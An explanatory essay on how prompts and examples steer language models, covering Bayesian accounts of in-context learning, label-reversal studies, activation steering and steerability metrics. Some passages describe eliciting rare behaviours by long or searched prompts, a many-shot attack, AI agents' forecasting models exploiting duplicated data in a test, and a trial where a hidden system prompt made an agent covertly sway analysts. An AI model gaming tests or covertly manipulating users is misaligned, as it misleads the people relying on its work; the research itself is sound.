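# Steering language models with prompts and examples, and the limits of doing so

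## What it means to steer a language model with a prompt

A language model is a computer program that writes text one small piece at a time, choosing each piece by how likely it is to follow the text so far. Users mostly control it by writing to it. They ask for something, add conditions, paste in samples of the answer they want, or tell it to answer as a lawyer would. The *prompt* is all the text the model receives before it writes its answer. Steering with a prompt means choosing that text to get a particular kind of answer, without changing the model itself.

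### Tokens, probabilities and what the user controls

Language models process text as *tokens*, which are words, parts of words, or punctuation marks. *Controlling Large Language Model Outputs* (Ji, Goldstein and Lohn, 2023) calls the models "complex probability-calculating machines". Given a prompt, a model computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. A step called *decoding* then picks one token, usually one of the more probable ones, and adds it to the end of the text. The model computes new probabilities for the longer text, and the process repeats until the answer is complete.

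Suppose the text so far is "The nurse put on". A model might give "her" a probability of 0.30 as the next word, "a" 0.15 and "his" 0.04 (these numbers are invented). The model learned these probabilities from patterns in its training text. Adding a sentence at the front that introduces the nurse as Peter would raise the probability of "his" and lower that of "her". Every prompting technique similarly uses the text in the prompt to change the probabilities of what comes next.

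In symbols, call the prompt x and the answer y. *Training Language Models with Language Feedback* (2022) describes a model as something that takes an input and produces a distribution over completions, which mathematicians write as p(y | x), the probability of y given x. For an answer of n tokens the loop above makes it a product:

p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) · p(y₂ | x, y₁) · … · p(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

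The user chooses x but not p, which depends on the model's *weights*, the numbers that training adjusts. GPT-3, introduced in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), had 175 billion weights.

Decoding usually involves chance, so the same prompt can produce different answers on different runs. OpenAI's customer guide *Prompt engineering* warns of this and calls prompting "a mix of art and science". A claim that a prompt works is therefore about the distribution of answers it produces, and one good answer is weak evidence for it.

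### Base models and assistants

Developers train a model's weights in two stages. In *pretraining*, the model learns to predict the next token of a very large body of text, much of it from the web. The resulting *base model* is good at continuing documents. If asked for a short story about a bear at the beach, it may write the story, but it may also add a second writing exercise, since web pages that contain one exercise often contain several. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes this as a problem with the training objective, because predicting the next token of a web page is a different goal from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely.

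*Post-training* is all the training that turns a base model into an assistant. Ouyang's team at OpenAI post-trained GPT-3 in three steps, with the help of 40 contractors. First, the contractors wrote sample answers to prompts, and the team trained GPT-3 further on about 13,000 prompts with such answers, which is called *fine-tuning*. Next, the contractors ranked outputs for the same prompt, and the team trained a second model to predict their preferences. Finally, the team used reinforcement learning to make the fine-tuned model more likely to produce outputs that the second model scored highly.

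The contractors preferred the resulting assistant, InstructGPT, to GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time. When the team gave GPT-3 a prompt full of examples, the figure fell to 71%. A good prompt therefore gave GPT-3 part of the improvement that post-training added, but a large gap remained. The contractors judged general usefulness, mostly on requests from OpenAI's customers, so these results do not show how well prompts prevent any particular kind of bad output.

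Like a base model, an assistant computes p(y | x), the probability of a response y given a prompt x, token by token. Post-training has changed p so that the assistant usually follows an instruction in x. With a base model, people got better results by writing the opening of a document that would naturally continue with the answer they wanted than by giving it an instruction.

### One request, four ways to steer it

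A user who asks a model to "Describe a nurse's working day" may not want the answer to assume that the nurse is a woman. The user could express this preference in the prompt in any of these forms.

| Method | What goes into the prompt besides the request | Who usually writes it |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | "Refer to the nurse as 'they' throughout." | The user or the developer |
| Sample answers | Short descriptions of a pilot's, a cook's and a teacher's day, none of which gives the person's sex | The user or the developer |
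| Role | "You write job profiles for a careers service open to everyone." | The user or the developer |
| System prompt | Standing text ahead of every user's message, containing any of the above | The developer or operator of the product |

An instruction is the most direct of these, and it relies on post-training. The wording in the table follows the advice in Anthropic's *Prompting best practices*, a guide to the company's Claude models, to say what the model should do rather than what it should avoid. The guide also recommends giving the reason for an instruction. Its example replaces a bare ban on ellipses with the explanation that a text-to-speech engine will read the answer aloud and cannot pronounce them.

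Sample answers contain no instructions, but they *prime* the model to continue in the same way. Brown and colleagues introduced the standard terms for this practice. A *zero-shot* prompt only describes the task, a *one-shot* prompt adds one worked example, and a *few-shot* prompt adds as many as fit, typically 10 to 100 for GPT-3. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, GPT-3 answered 64.3% correctly with no examples, 68.0% with one and 71.2% with several, using the same weights each time. Brown and colleagues called this ability *in-context learning* and deliberately left open whether the model learns a new task on the spot or recognises one from its training. A later Bayesian account treats the examples as evidence about what kind of text the model is continuing.

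A model may also copy features of the examples that the prompt's writer didn't intend it to copy. If all three sample descriptions are forty words long and begin at dawn, the description of the nurse's day may well do the same. Anthropic advises varying the examples for this reason. These unrequested changes are called *side effects*, and formal measures of *steerability* include them along with how far and how accurately a prompt moves the output.

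Assigning a role takes even less effort. Anthropic claims that even one sentence makes a difference to behaviour and tone, and gives "You are a helpful coding assistant specializing in Python" as an example. But a role is less exact than an instruction. The careers-service line in the table doesn't mention pronouns, so it helps only if the model associates careers-service writers with neutral language.

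Unlike the other three rows, the system prompt is a place to put text, and it can contain all three. Microsoft's *System prompt engineering* defines it as a set of natural-language instructions that runs behind the scenes and shapes every response people receive. The equivalent in OpenAI's developer interface is a developer message. OpenAI's guide recommends starting this message with the assistant's identity, followed by instructions, examples and background material, in that order. It compares the developer message to a function in a computer program and the user's message to the function's arguments.

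In a commercial chatbot, the user controls only part of x, which includes at least a system prompt s and the user's message u. The answer comes from p(y | s, u). The user chooses u and often cannot read s. A developer who buys access to the model chooses s. The company that trained the model chooses p, which determines what happens when s and u conflict.

OpenAI publishes its intended answer to that last question in its Model Spec. Under the October 2025 version (OpenAI, 2025), the model should obey developers and users except in specific categories that call for a refusal or a safer reply. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that some rules are hard, meaning they outrank any prompt from a developer or user. The model should refuse to help with a bomb, for example, however the request is worded. Other rules are defaults that a prompt can change, so a user who asks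 for a roast should generally get one despite a default against abuse. OpenAI acknowledges that its production models do not yet fully match the Model Spec, partly because training cannot cover every situation and partly because a model can behave well in training for reasons that do not carry over elsewhere.

The company also decides which kinds of prompt a customer may send. Developers used to be able to write the first words of Claude's answer and have the model continue from there, which made it easy to force a format or skip a preamble. Anthropic removed that option starting with its Claude 4.6 models and Claude Mythos Preview, and such requests to these models now return an error.

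### Why people try the prompt first

The obvious reason to prompt a model rather than fine-tune it is that prompting needs far less data. Brown and colleagues reported that fine-tuning typically used thousands to hundreds of thousands of labelled examples for each task, while a few-shot prompt typically contained 10 to 100. A new instruction in a prompt also takes effect on the next request, and the developer can delete it if it makes the results worse.

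Many customers can do little to steer a model besides prompt it. They reach the model through an API, an interface that lets their software send text and receive text back. Ji and colleagues explain that third-party developers can build products this way without direct access to the model. Someone who downloads an open model can retrain its weights, but a company renting a private one can use only the methods the provider offers. These may include fine-tuning, on terms the provider sets and can change. OpenAI's *Model optimization* now carries a notice that its fine-tuning workflows are moving into legacy documentation.

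Suppliers give similar advice. OpenAI's *Fine tuning* recommends writing tests that measure the output, then prompting the model, then considering fine-tuning for some uses. OpenAI's *Optimizing LLM Accuracy* cautions against treating these techniques as successive steps, since they solve different problems. That seems right, and it matters particularly for bias. The low price of prompting justifies trying it first but doesn't make it more likely to be enough.

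### The outputs people want to prevent

*Toxic text* is insulting, hateful or threatening language. Researchers usually score it with a classifier, a separate model trained on examples labelled by people. A reader can often recognise toxicity in a single output, although the roast shows that words that would be a failure in one conversation can be acceptable when the user has asked for them.

*Stereotyped text* is harder to catch, because it need not contain anything offensive. Brown and colleagues gave GPT-3 openings such as "He was very" and "She was very", had it continue them many times, and counted the descriptive words. "Beautiful" appeared 158 times with the female pronoun, while the average descriptive word appeared with it about 24 times. Any one of those sentences would pass as a compliment. In a similar test on religion, "violent", "terrorism" and "terrorist" appeared more often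 in continuations about Islam than in those about other faiths.

For race, Brown and colleagues scored how positive or negative the accompanying words were, and "Black" ranked lowest in five of the seven models tested. They cautioned that their prompts explicitly asked for text about race, and that a passage about slavery will score as negative without being hostile to anyone. Their method shows that the models' word choices differ by group, but deciding whether a given difference is harmful takes further argument.

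*Unequal decisions about people* can arise when somebody uses a model to sort, score or approve them. For example, a model might recommend only one of two job applications that are identical except for the applicant's name. It may give polite and sensible reasons for each decision, so the fault is visible only when someone compares the two. *Bias* is a systematic difference in how a model describes or treats social groups, and it covers both these decisions and stereotyped text. *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (Tamkin, Brundage and colleagues, 2021) gives one suggested starting point for thinking about model bias, which is the idea of "protected classes" in discrimination law, the groups that the law shields from unequal treatment.

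A user reading one answer at a time is therefore in a fair position to notice toxicity and a poor one to notice bias.

### The workshop of October 2020

Prompting with examples became common practice with GPT-3. Brown and colleagues tested the model on more than two dozen datasets without fine-tuning, and found that the benefit of examples often grew with model size. The same paper included the bias tests described above.

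On 14 October 2020, researchers from OpenAI, Stanford and other universities met to discuss the new model. Tamkin and colleagues summarised the meeting, including nine possible remedies for harmful bias. Five of them work on the model through its training:

- changing the initial training data
- tagging that data so that the model learns to tell kinds of content apart
- training models to be more "fact-aware"
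- fine-tuning on data with desired properties
- reinforcement learning from human feedback

Three more check the model or its output from outside: a separate model that filters the first one's output, larger suites of bias tests before release, and red-teaming, in which people try to make the model fail. The last is to use the model's own knowledge, for instance through careful prompt design.

The participants thought none of the nine approaches was a complete solution. Human feedback raises the question of who the humans are and who picks them. Filters can silence the groups they are meant to protect, for example by blocking a slur that members of a minority have reclaimed. One participant argued that changing the training data is an awkward remedy for a general-purpose system, because people usually analyse bias within a particular use. By that argument, prompts have an advantage, because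 a developer can write one for a specific use.

Three years later Ji and colleagues reviewed the available controls and still found them "more like sledgehammers than scalpels". They called it misleading to suppose that developers could gain perfect control of a model by adjusting its inputs. A careers service that wants fair descriptions of nurses could accept less than perfect control, but it needs to know how much control it has and when it can rely on a prompt. It has to judge this from the prompt and the output alone, without the model's weights or training data.

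## How a prompt changes what a model writes

Developers train a base model to continue many kinds of documents. A recipe, a court judgment and a quarrel on a web forum use different words and tend to continue in different ways. To predict the next token well, the model therefore has to infer from the opening of a text what kind of text it is. *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) proposed that prompting works through this ability.

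Their example is a prompt with the lines "Albert Einstein was German" and "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian", followed by "Marie Curie was". GPT-3 gives the highest probability to "Polish", although the prompt contains no instruction to give a nationality. Short biographies usually go from a name to a nationality to an occupation. On this account, the two finished lines make it probable that the text belongs with such biographies, where a nationality follows the name.

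### The prompt as evidence about the document

Write t for a type of document, x for the prompt and y for the answer, as before. The account splits the probability of an answer into two parts and adds up over all the types:

p(y | x) = Σₜ p(y | t, x) · p(t | x)

The factor p(t | x) is the probability that the text is of type t given the prompt x, and p(y | t, x) is the probability of the answer y given that type and prompt. By Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability in light of evidence, p(t | x) is proportional to p(x | t) · p(t). The *prior*, p(t), is the type's probability before any prompt, and the *likelihood*, p(x | t), measures how well the prompt fits the type.

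Suppose the careers service wants job descriptions that never give the worker's sex. For simplicity, assume there are only two types of text, descriptions of that kind and everything else, and that the wanted type has a prior probability of 2%. Assume also that each sample description in the prompt is three times as likely under the wanted type as under the other. (These numbers are invented.) The odds of the wanted type start at 2 to 98, and each sample triples them. After three samples they are 54 to 98, a probability of 36%. After a fourth they are 162 to 98, or 62%.

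| Samples in the prompt | Prior of 2% | Prior of 1 in 100,000 | Prior of zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 0.001% | 0 |
| 3 | 36% | 0.03% | 0 |
| 4 | 62% | 0.08% | 0 |
| 8 | 99% | 6% | 0 |
| 11 | over 99.9% | 64% | 0 |

A type 2,000 times rarer needs eleven samples for its probability to pass one half, compared with four for the more common type. It needs only seven more because each sample multiplies its odds, which quickly makes up for a small prior. A prior of zero stays at zero no matter how many samples there are.

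The type of text then affects how likely particular words are. Suppose an answer avoids "he" and "she" 95% of the time under the wanted type and 30% of the time otherwise. With no samples, the chance of avoiding them is 0.02 × 0.95 + 0.98 × 0.30, or 31%. With four samples, it is about 70%. Most of the remaining failures occur when the text belongs to some other type, which still has a 38% chance.

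Xie and colleagues proved a version of this for an idealised model. They assumed that the model reproduces its pretraining distribution exactly, that a single hidden "concept" governs each pretraining document, and that the prompt's concept appears in the pretraining data. But a list of examples doesn't read like a pretraining document. In a real biography, an occupation follows "German", while in a list of people and their nationalities, another person's name does. Every join between two examples is therefore misleading evidence about the concept. Xie and colleagues showed that if the information inside each example outweighs this misleading evidence, the model's predictions become as good as possible as the number of examples grows. Longer examples carry more information, and their questions count as evidence along with their answers.

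To test their Bayesian account of in-context learning, Xie and colleagues trained small models on about 10 million tokens of artificial text built from five concepts. Accuracy rose with the number and length of the examples, as the theory predicts. In-context learning failed when the training text contained only one concept, and when prompts were built from concepts absent from the training text (the last column of the table). A survey, *The Mystery of In-Context Learning* (2023), credits Xie and colleagues with the first Bayesian reading of in-context learning and lists several later ones. None of this work shows that a model trained on the web contains a tidy list of document types, and the toy experiment could not have shown it.

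### What the examples teach

Several parts of an example in a prompt could affect what a model writes. To separate their effects, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, used classification and multiple-choice tasks, in which each example pairs a text with a label, such as a film review with "positive". They replaced the correct labels with random ones. With sixteen examples in the prompt, scores fell by only 0 to 5 percentage points across six models, each used in two ways, which suggests that the models were not learning the task from the pairs.

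Other changes lowered scores more. Replacing the example texts with unrelated sentences lowered them by 3 to 16 points in most of the set-ups. Replacing the labels with random English words lowered them by 5 to 16 points when the model predicted the label directly. Min and colleagues concluded that examples mostly show what the inputs look like, which answers are allowed and how the two are laid out. The model already learned to link a glowing review with the word "positive" during pretraining. This fits the Bayesian account fairly well, since in that account examples pick out a task the model can already do.

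Kossen, Gal and Rainforth (2023) disagreed with Min and colleagues in *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning*. They repeated the random-label test but measured the probability that the model gave to the correct label, whereas Min and colleagues had counted right and wrong answers. That probability can fall a lot before the model's answer changes. On the largest model they tested, LLaMa-2 with 70 billion weights, random labels hurt performance on all nine tasks. The harm grew with the number of examples and was greater in larger models. Min and colleagues had mostly used sixteen examples, and only one of their models had more than 20 billion weights.

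Kossen and colleagues also built a task that no pretraining data could contain. They took private messages between two of the paper's authors and asked models to say who had written each one. All but one of the models did better than chance, so those models must have used the labels. This suggests that a strict version of the Bayesian account, in which the prompt can only select from a fixed stock of tasks, is wrong. The result is still compatible with a looser version, because the web does contain texts sorted by author, and the examples could be filling in the details of a familiar kind of task.

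A harsher test reverses the labels, so that every positive review in the prompt is labeled "negative". Wei and colleagues ran this test on models of many sizes in *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (2023). They scored answers against the true labels, so a model that followed the reversed labels perfectly would score near zero. Small models hardly changed their answers, but the accuracy of text-davinci-002, a large OpenAI model, fell from 90.3% to 22.5%. Wei and colleagues concluded that large models can override what they learned in pretraining.

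Kossen and colleagues dispute the word "override". The models they tested also followed reversed labels better than chance, but their predictions remained much less certain than with normal labels, and the gap had stopped narrowing by the time the prompt was full. Adding an instruction that explained the reversal helped at first and then made no difference. They also found that examples near the end of the prompt had more influence, whereas a simple Bayesian learner would weight every example equally. Both teams agree that large models use the labels, but they disagree about whether a prompt can ever fully cancel a tendency learned in pretraining.

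The evidence on small models is mixed, so size alone does not determine whether a model can learn reversed labels. *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (2025) reports that small models' predictions matched reversed labels 51.6% and 52.6% of the time on two sets of reviews, about what chance would give. It also reports a "semantic override rate" of exactly zero, but that rate can only be zero, because it counts predictions that match both the true label and the reversed one. *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) found that every model it tested, including two with little more than a billion weights, could learn reversed labels on tasks about understanding a given text.

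Randomly labelling the examples in a prompt does little harm, but giving them all the same label can sharply reduce accuracy. In *In-Context Fixation*, Liu (2026) gave six base models eight descriptions of animals, all labelled "cat", and then a description of a dog. The models ranked "dog" above "cat" at most 12% of the time, compared with 51% to 86% after a balanced set of labels. The largest model, Qwen3-8B, was 42% accurate when seven of the eight labels were "cat" and 0% accurate when all eight were. When the labels were a mixture of nonsense words such as "foo" and "vex", four models put 42% to 67% of their probability on those words and less than 0.2% on "dog".

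Liu takes the nonsense result as evidence against the Bayesian account because a Bayesian learner should treat varied nonsense as uninformative. But eight nonsense labels are good evidence that the document's labels are nonsense, and a model that infers this should keep producing them. The jump at the eighth "cat" also fits the Bayesian account, since a single "dog" label rules out a document in which the answer is always "cat". Whether or not that account is right, someone who writes sample answers also sets the range of answers, and if the samples happen to share a feature, every later answer may share it too.

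### What happens inside the model

The Bayesian account describes the model's output probabilities but doesn't explain how the model computes them. A transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, passes each token through a stack of layers. At each layer the token has a list of numbers, its *activations*. A mechanism called attention lets the activations at one token draw on those at earlier tokens, and a prompt can affect the answer only through attention.

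Liu traced the cat-and-dog failure along this route. In Llama-3.2-1B, which has 16 layers, a readout of layers 9 to 11 gave the right answer nearly every time, even when all the labels were "cat". By layer 14 the readout was always wrong. In another small model, Pythia-1B, Liu copied the attention activations of three layers from a run with correct labels into a run with identical ones. This raised the probability of "dog" from 0.048 to 0.431, close to the 0.443 in the run with correct labels. Since the prompt text stayed the same, the test shows that changing those activations caused the answer to change.

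Two studies from 2023 transplanted activations between runs to find out how a set of examples affects a model internally. Hendel, Geva and Globerson, in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, gave a model examples of a simple task, such as naming the colour of a fruit. They copied the activations from one middle layer, at one position after the examples, into a run on a new fruit with no examples. The model still did the task most of the time. They called these activations a *task vector*. Todd, Li and colleagues, in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, traced the effect to a small number of attention heads, the separate units that carry out attention within a layer. They averaged each head's output over many prompts for the same task and summed the averages. Adding this sum, a *function vector*, to the activations while the model processed ordinary text could make it perform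 the task there, for example by giving the opposite of a word.

A model can compress a list of examples into a small set of numbers that represents roughly the instruction "now give the colour". But most of the tasks had one-word answers, so this may not hold for a writing style, which has to last for paragraphs.

Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, looked at longer answers. They had a model write an answer under a steering prompt, for instance one that called for flattery. They then ran the same answer through the model again without the steering text and subtracted:

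Δᵢ = aᵢ(with the steering text) − aᵢ(without it)

Here aᵢ stands for the activations at the i-th token of the answer in a given layer, so Δᵢ is the change the prompt caused in them. In this notation, every prompt is a change the model makes to its own activations. The changes were very uneven across tokens. A prompt for flattery had a strong effect at some tokens and almost none at others. An instruction to call the nurse "they" would presumably show the same pattern, with most of its effect where the model would write a pronoun.

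Prompting differs from the usual form of activation steering, which adds the same vector at every token. Heyman and Vandeputte trained a substitute for the prompt that adds one fixed direction but uses the activations to set its strength at each token. From layer 10 of Llama-3.2-3B onwards, the substitute for a flattery prompt came closer to that prompt's effect than other instructions to flatter did. Evidently, two prompts that mean the same to a reader can have quite different effects inside the model. The substitute failed to reproduce the effect of several kinds of formatting instruction, which suggests that one direction is not enough to describe them and that a persona may well be mechanically simpler than an instruction about layout.

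### Why a bare instruction works after post-training

For a base model, "Describe a nurse's working day" is only evidence about the document it is continuing, which may still be a list of writing exercises. Worked examples in the prompt rule that out by showing requests followed by answers. Fine-tuning a model on requests and good answers, as Ouyang's team did with GPT-3, makes the examples unnecessary. In Bayesian terms, fine-tuning raises the prior probability that a compliant answer follows a request so much that the request alone is enough to get one.

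The layout of a chat adds to the effect, because assistants learn from text in which fixed markers separate the user's message from the reply. Liu's identical labels also misled assistants when the prompt omitted these markers, with gaps of 52 to 87 points between balanced and identical labels. Restoring the markers cut the gap to 18 points in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, though the benefit varied between model families.

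In a base model, the prior probability of a document type should roughly follow how common that type is in the pretraining data. Post-training with rewards weakens this link because it raises the probability of outputs that score well, however rare they are in any body of text. One can still write the assistant's probabilities as a sum over types, but the weights no longer estimate frequencies, and nothing in the training requires the model to update them by Bayes' rule.

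How closely a model follows the examples in its prompt depends partly on choices made in post-training. In their reversed-label experiments, Wei and colleagues compared PaLM, a Google base model, with Flan-PaLM, the same model after fine-tuning on tasks phrased as instructions. When every label in the prompt was reversed, PaLM's accuracy against the correct labels fell as low as 31%, so it was often following the prompt. Flan-PaLM's accuracy never fell clearly below chance. Fine-tuning had made the model less likely to contradict a word's ordinary meaning, but better at learning arbitrary labels such as "foo" and "bar", by 9.6 points in the smallest version. *Symbol tuning improves in-context learning in language models* (2023) reports that further fine-tuning, on examples with arbitrary symbols as labels, restored the ability to follow reversed labels.

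Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, tested the account more directly. Suppose a model has seen the results of 50 coin tosses and must predict another. If it first makes up some further tosses, it gains no information about the coin, so on average its prediction should not change. Every Bayesian learner has this property (the *martingale property*) when the order of the data is irrelevant. In the coin tests, most models passed when they made up 25 tosses, with GPT-4 the main exception, but violations were more frequent at 100. With numbers drawn from a bell curve, most models failed even over short runs. Falck and colleagues conclude that in-context learning is not Bayesian, and suggest that instruction tuning may be why GPT-3 did better on the coins than GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

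For exact Bayesian updating, that seems right. But someone choosing sample answers only needs more and clearer evidence to move the output predictably. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, tested something close to this on assistants, mainly Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They filled the prompt with up to 128 exchanges in which the assistant had answered yes-or-no questions in character, for example as a narcissist, then measured the probability that it would answer the next question the same way. As they added exchanges, this probability rose slowly, then steeply, then levelled off, much as in the second column of the table above.

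One difference from the worked example matters in practice. There, each sample multiplied the odds by three, however many had gone before. Bigelow and colleagues found that further examples add less and less. Their formula for N examples is

log odds = b + γ · N^(1−α)

where b reflects the prior, γ the strength of the evidence and α the rate at which extra examples lose force. With α at zero this is the worked example. With α at 0.5 (an invented value), the careers service would need 13 samples where it needed four, and the type with a prior of 1 in 100,000 would need 110 where it needed eleven. A rare manner of writing becomes expensive to reach by example alone.

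Bigelow and colleagues added a term for activation steering to the formula, fitted it to part of their data, and predicted the rest with a correlation of 0.98. That is impressive, but the test was narrow, since the held-out data came from other steering strengths with the same personas and range of prompt lengths. The formula has four adjustable numbers, describes averages over many prompts better than single runs, and covers only a choice between one behaviour and its absence. The result supports the account's broad shape, including the abrupt change in behaviour that a few more examples can cause after many have had little effect.

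### Prompts that exist and prompts that someone can find

If evidence accumulates like this, enough of it should bring out almost anything a model can write. In *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, Wolf, Wies and colleagues (2023) proved that if a model shows a behaviour with a probability above zero, some prompts make that behaviour likely, and longer prompts can make it more likely. The proof assumes that the model's output is a weighted mixture of two components, one that shows the behaviour and one that does not, and that text from the two remains distinguishable as it gets longer. A long enough stretch of text from the first component then serves as the prompt. The length needed grows only with the logarithm of that component's rarity, as in the worked example. Post-training that makes a behaviour rare without removing it therefore makes the required prompt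 longer, but such a prompt still exists.

In *What's the Magic Word?*, Bhargava, Witkowski and colleagues (2023) took passages from Wikipedia and searched for up to ten tokens to place in front of each, so that a chosen token would become the model's most probable continuation. They succeeded more than 97% of the time when the chosen token was the one that really came next in the passage, and at least 85% of the time when it was among the 75 tokens the model had ranked as most likely. Some short prompts turned the least likely token into the most likely one. The paper also includes a theorem on which outputs a single attention layer cannot reach.

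Neither result helps the careers service much. Wolf and colleagues build their prompt from text that the wanted component would produce, but nobody can isolate that component in a real model and sample from it. Bhargava and colleagues found their tokens with a computer search that used the internals of an open model, and a customer who rents a model through an API cannot run such a search. The tokens may also make no sense to a reader. They only had to control one token of the continuation, whereas a job description has hundreds, and the search did not limit side effects on the rest.

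The worked example has the same limitation, because the conclusion that the service should write four samples depended on being given the prior and the strength of each sample. A real user knows neither number and can estimate them only by trying prompts and counting the results.

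## How far prompts move a model, and how this is measured

To measure how well prompts work, researchers first have to decide what counts as success. If a careers service asks a model for a longer description of a nurse's day, it could check whether the text got longer, whether it got longer by the right amount, whether anything else changed, or whether the result is the text it had in mind. Each test is harder to pass than the one before, and prompts that do very well on the first can do badly on the last. This probably explains why some researchers describe prompts as powerful and others describe models as hard to steer.

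### One added sentence

The simplest measure is how often a model chooses one of two answers. *Evaluating LLM Research Agents as Tests of Return Predictability* (2026) used it on three commercial AI agents that judged whether a signal in financial data could help an investor time the market. Each agent analysed the same 160 samples once under each of three prompts: a neutral one, one with an extra sentence saying that earlier research had found a genuine signal, and one with an extra sentence saying that timing was very unlikely to work. The table gives the share of samples in which each agent reached a positive conclusion.

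| Agent | Sceptical sentence | Neutral prompt | Optimistic sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus | 32% | 46% | 61% |
| Sol | 19% | 38% | 59% |
| Terra | 34% | 68% | 87% |

The gap between the sceptical and optimistic prompts ranges from 29 points for Opus to 53 for Terra. Some movement is reasonable, since a human statistician would also take earlier research into account, especially when the data are weak. But the optimistic sentence produced more positive conclusions even in samples with no signal.

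The sentence also seems to have had a side effect on how often Terra's forecasting models exploited a flaw in the test. The resampled data contained duplicated values, and models exploited them in 19 runs with the neutral prompt, 17 with the optimistic one and only five with the sceptical one, a difference that could not be detected from the conclusions alone.

### A hidden lean

A system prompt can influence people who never see it. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (October 2026) starts from the usual assumption that experts who hand work to an AI agent still make the important decisions themselves. To test this, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin (*Who’s Aligned to Whom?*) ran a randomised trial in which 50 professional analysts each used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to evaluate an advisory programme for a fictional farming cooperative.

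The analysts had to make four decisions about method, each with two defensible options. One was whether to measure crop yield per hectare or per dollar spent (Turner, 2026, *AI advice and expert judgment*). A coin flip decided which option the agent would favour, and the agent then made the best honest case for it. The instruction to favour that option was in the agent's system prompt (Lasser, 2026, *Will we soon vote on system prompts for governments?*). The analysts did not know about this instruction.

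The analysts chose the option the agent favoured 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. That means they chose a given option 86% of the time when the agent favoured it and about 14% of the time when it favoured the other, a difference of 72 points. The agent's preference could affect the analysts only through what the agent wrote and did, so the prompt must have changed the agent's behaviour at least as much as it changed the analysts' choices. Its effect on the agent was therefore at least 72 points.

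Among analysts in the trial who had taken a side before the agent argued for one, 60% switched when the agent disagreed with them and 6% switched when it agreed, according to the Romanian news report *Agenții AI pot influența judecata experților* (Mediafax).

The agent also had a lean on the final recommendation, whether to extend or end the programme, but the effect was much smaller. Herdağdelen and colleagues put it at 17 points, which could be chance with 50 participants (p = 0.069). By then the analysts had numerical results to compare with a threshold set in the task. However, the leans on the four earlier decisions alone predicted 82% of the recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common one. This analysis was exploratory, but it suggests that the prompt affected the recommendation mainly through the numbers behind it.

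The effect is probably smaller in ordinary work. Obozrevatel's *ИИ незаметно манипулирует нашими решениями*, a Ukrainian news report, notes that the researchers deliberately made the leans strong to measure their influence. Lasser points out that the task had low stakes and little to do with anyone's values. Both options were also defensible, so little in the agent's training worked against a prompt favoring either one. A prompt is less likely to succeed when it conflicts with something the developer trained into the model.

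### More steering and diminishing returns

These two experiments compared prompts that pushed in different directions, but did not vary how hard each one pushed. Miehling, Desmond and colleagues (2024) varied this in *Evaluating the Prompt Steerability of Large Language Models*. They used a collection of statements about 32 traits, such as agreeableness and narcissism. For each trait, they put some number k of these statements in the system prompt as principles for the model to follow. They then asked the model whether it would say other statements about the same trait, and estimated from its yes-or-no answers how likely it was to answer in line with the trait. They call the resulting probability distribution the model's *profile*.

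Their *steerability index* compares the profile before and after steering. For steering towards a trait it is

γₖ⁺ = [W(p, p⁺) − W(pₖ, p⁺)] / W(p⁺, p⁻)

Here p is the profile without steering and pₖ is the profile with k statements in the prompt. The profile p⁺ is that of an imaginary model that always answers in line with the trait, and p⁻ is that of one that always answers against it. W is the Wasserstein distance, which measures how much probability must move, and how far, to turn one distribution into another. A matching formula covers steering away from the trait.

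In a simplified example with invented numbers, suppose each profile is a single number and a model gives the agreeable answer 80% of the time without steering. Three agreeable principles raise this to 95%, so the index is (0.20 − 0.05) / 1, or 0.15. Three disagreeable principles lower it to 30%, so the index in that direction is (0.80 − 0.30) / 1, or 0.50. An index of zero means the prompt had no effect, and a negative index means the model moved the wrong way.

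Miehling and colleagues tested six fairly small models from Meta, IBM and Microsoft. With a single statement in the prompt, Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct had an average index of 0.22 towards a trait and 0.56 away from it. IBM's granite-7b-lab averaged only 0.05 and 0.16. As statements were added, the index generally rose higher and levelled off sooner for more advanced models. Miehling and colleagues suggest that these models need fewer statements to work out the intended behaviour, which makes the rest redundant. This fits the finding by Bigelow and colleagues that each further example in a prompt has less effect.

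Adding more statements to the prompt sometimes reduced how far it steered Microsoft's phi-3-medium. Miehling and colleagues suggest this may be because their prompts resemble a known attack that fills a prompt with examples of bad behaviour. A model with a defence against that attack might also resist a long list of principles.

The models were generally easier to steer away from a trait than towards it. Miehling and colleagues attribute the limits they found both to skewed starting points and to real differences in how easily the models move in each direction. It isn't possible to tell from the averages how much each contributes. The index divides by the distance between the two extremes, so a model that starts near one end can only get a low score in that direction. In the example above, no prompt could score more than 0.20 towards agreeableness.

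The highest possible scores in the two directions always add up to 1, so Llama's average of 0.56 away from the traits leaves at most 0.44 toward them. Its score of 0.22 toward them was therefore at least half of the highest possible, and if its average starting point was 0.78, it was the highest possible. The low score could come from resistance or from a lack of room. A developer would want to know which, because stronger steering might overcome resistance but can't move a model that already gives the wanted answer every time.

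### Steering the text without changing the rest

Each statement in Miehling's collection is labeled for only one trait, so the index can't show whether a prompt for agreeableness also made the model more talkative or changed its politics. To measure such side effects, *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation* (Chang, Schnabel and colleagues, 2025) scores several features of a text at once, each from 0 to 1. Each text is then a point in a space with one dimension per feature. The original text is z₀, the text the user wants is z\*, and the text the model writes is ẑ. The *steering error* is the straight-line distance between the last two, ‖z\* − ẑ‖.

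Chang and colleagues split this error into two parts. The part along the line from the original to the goal measures how much the model overdid or underdid what the user asked. The part at right angles to that line measures side effects.

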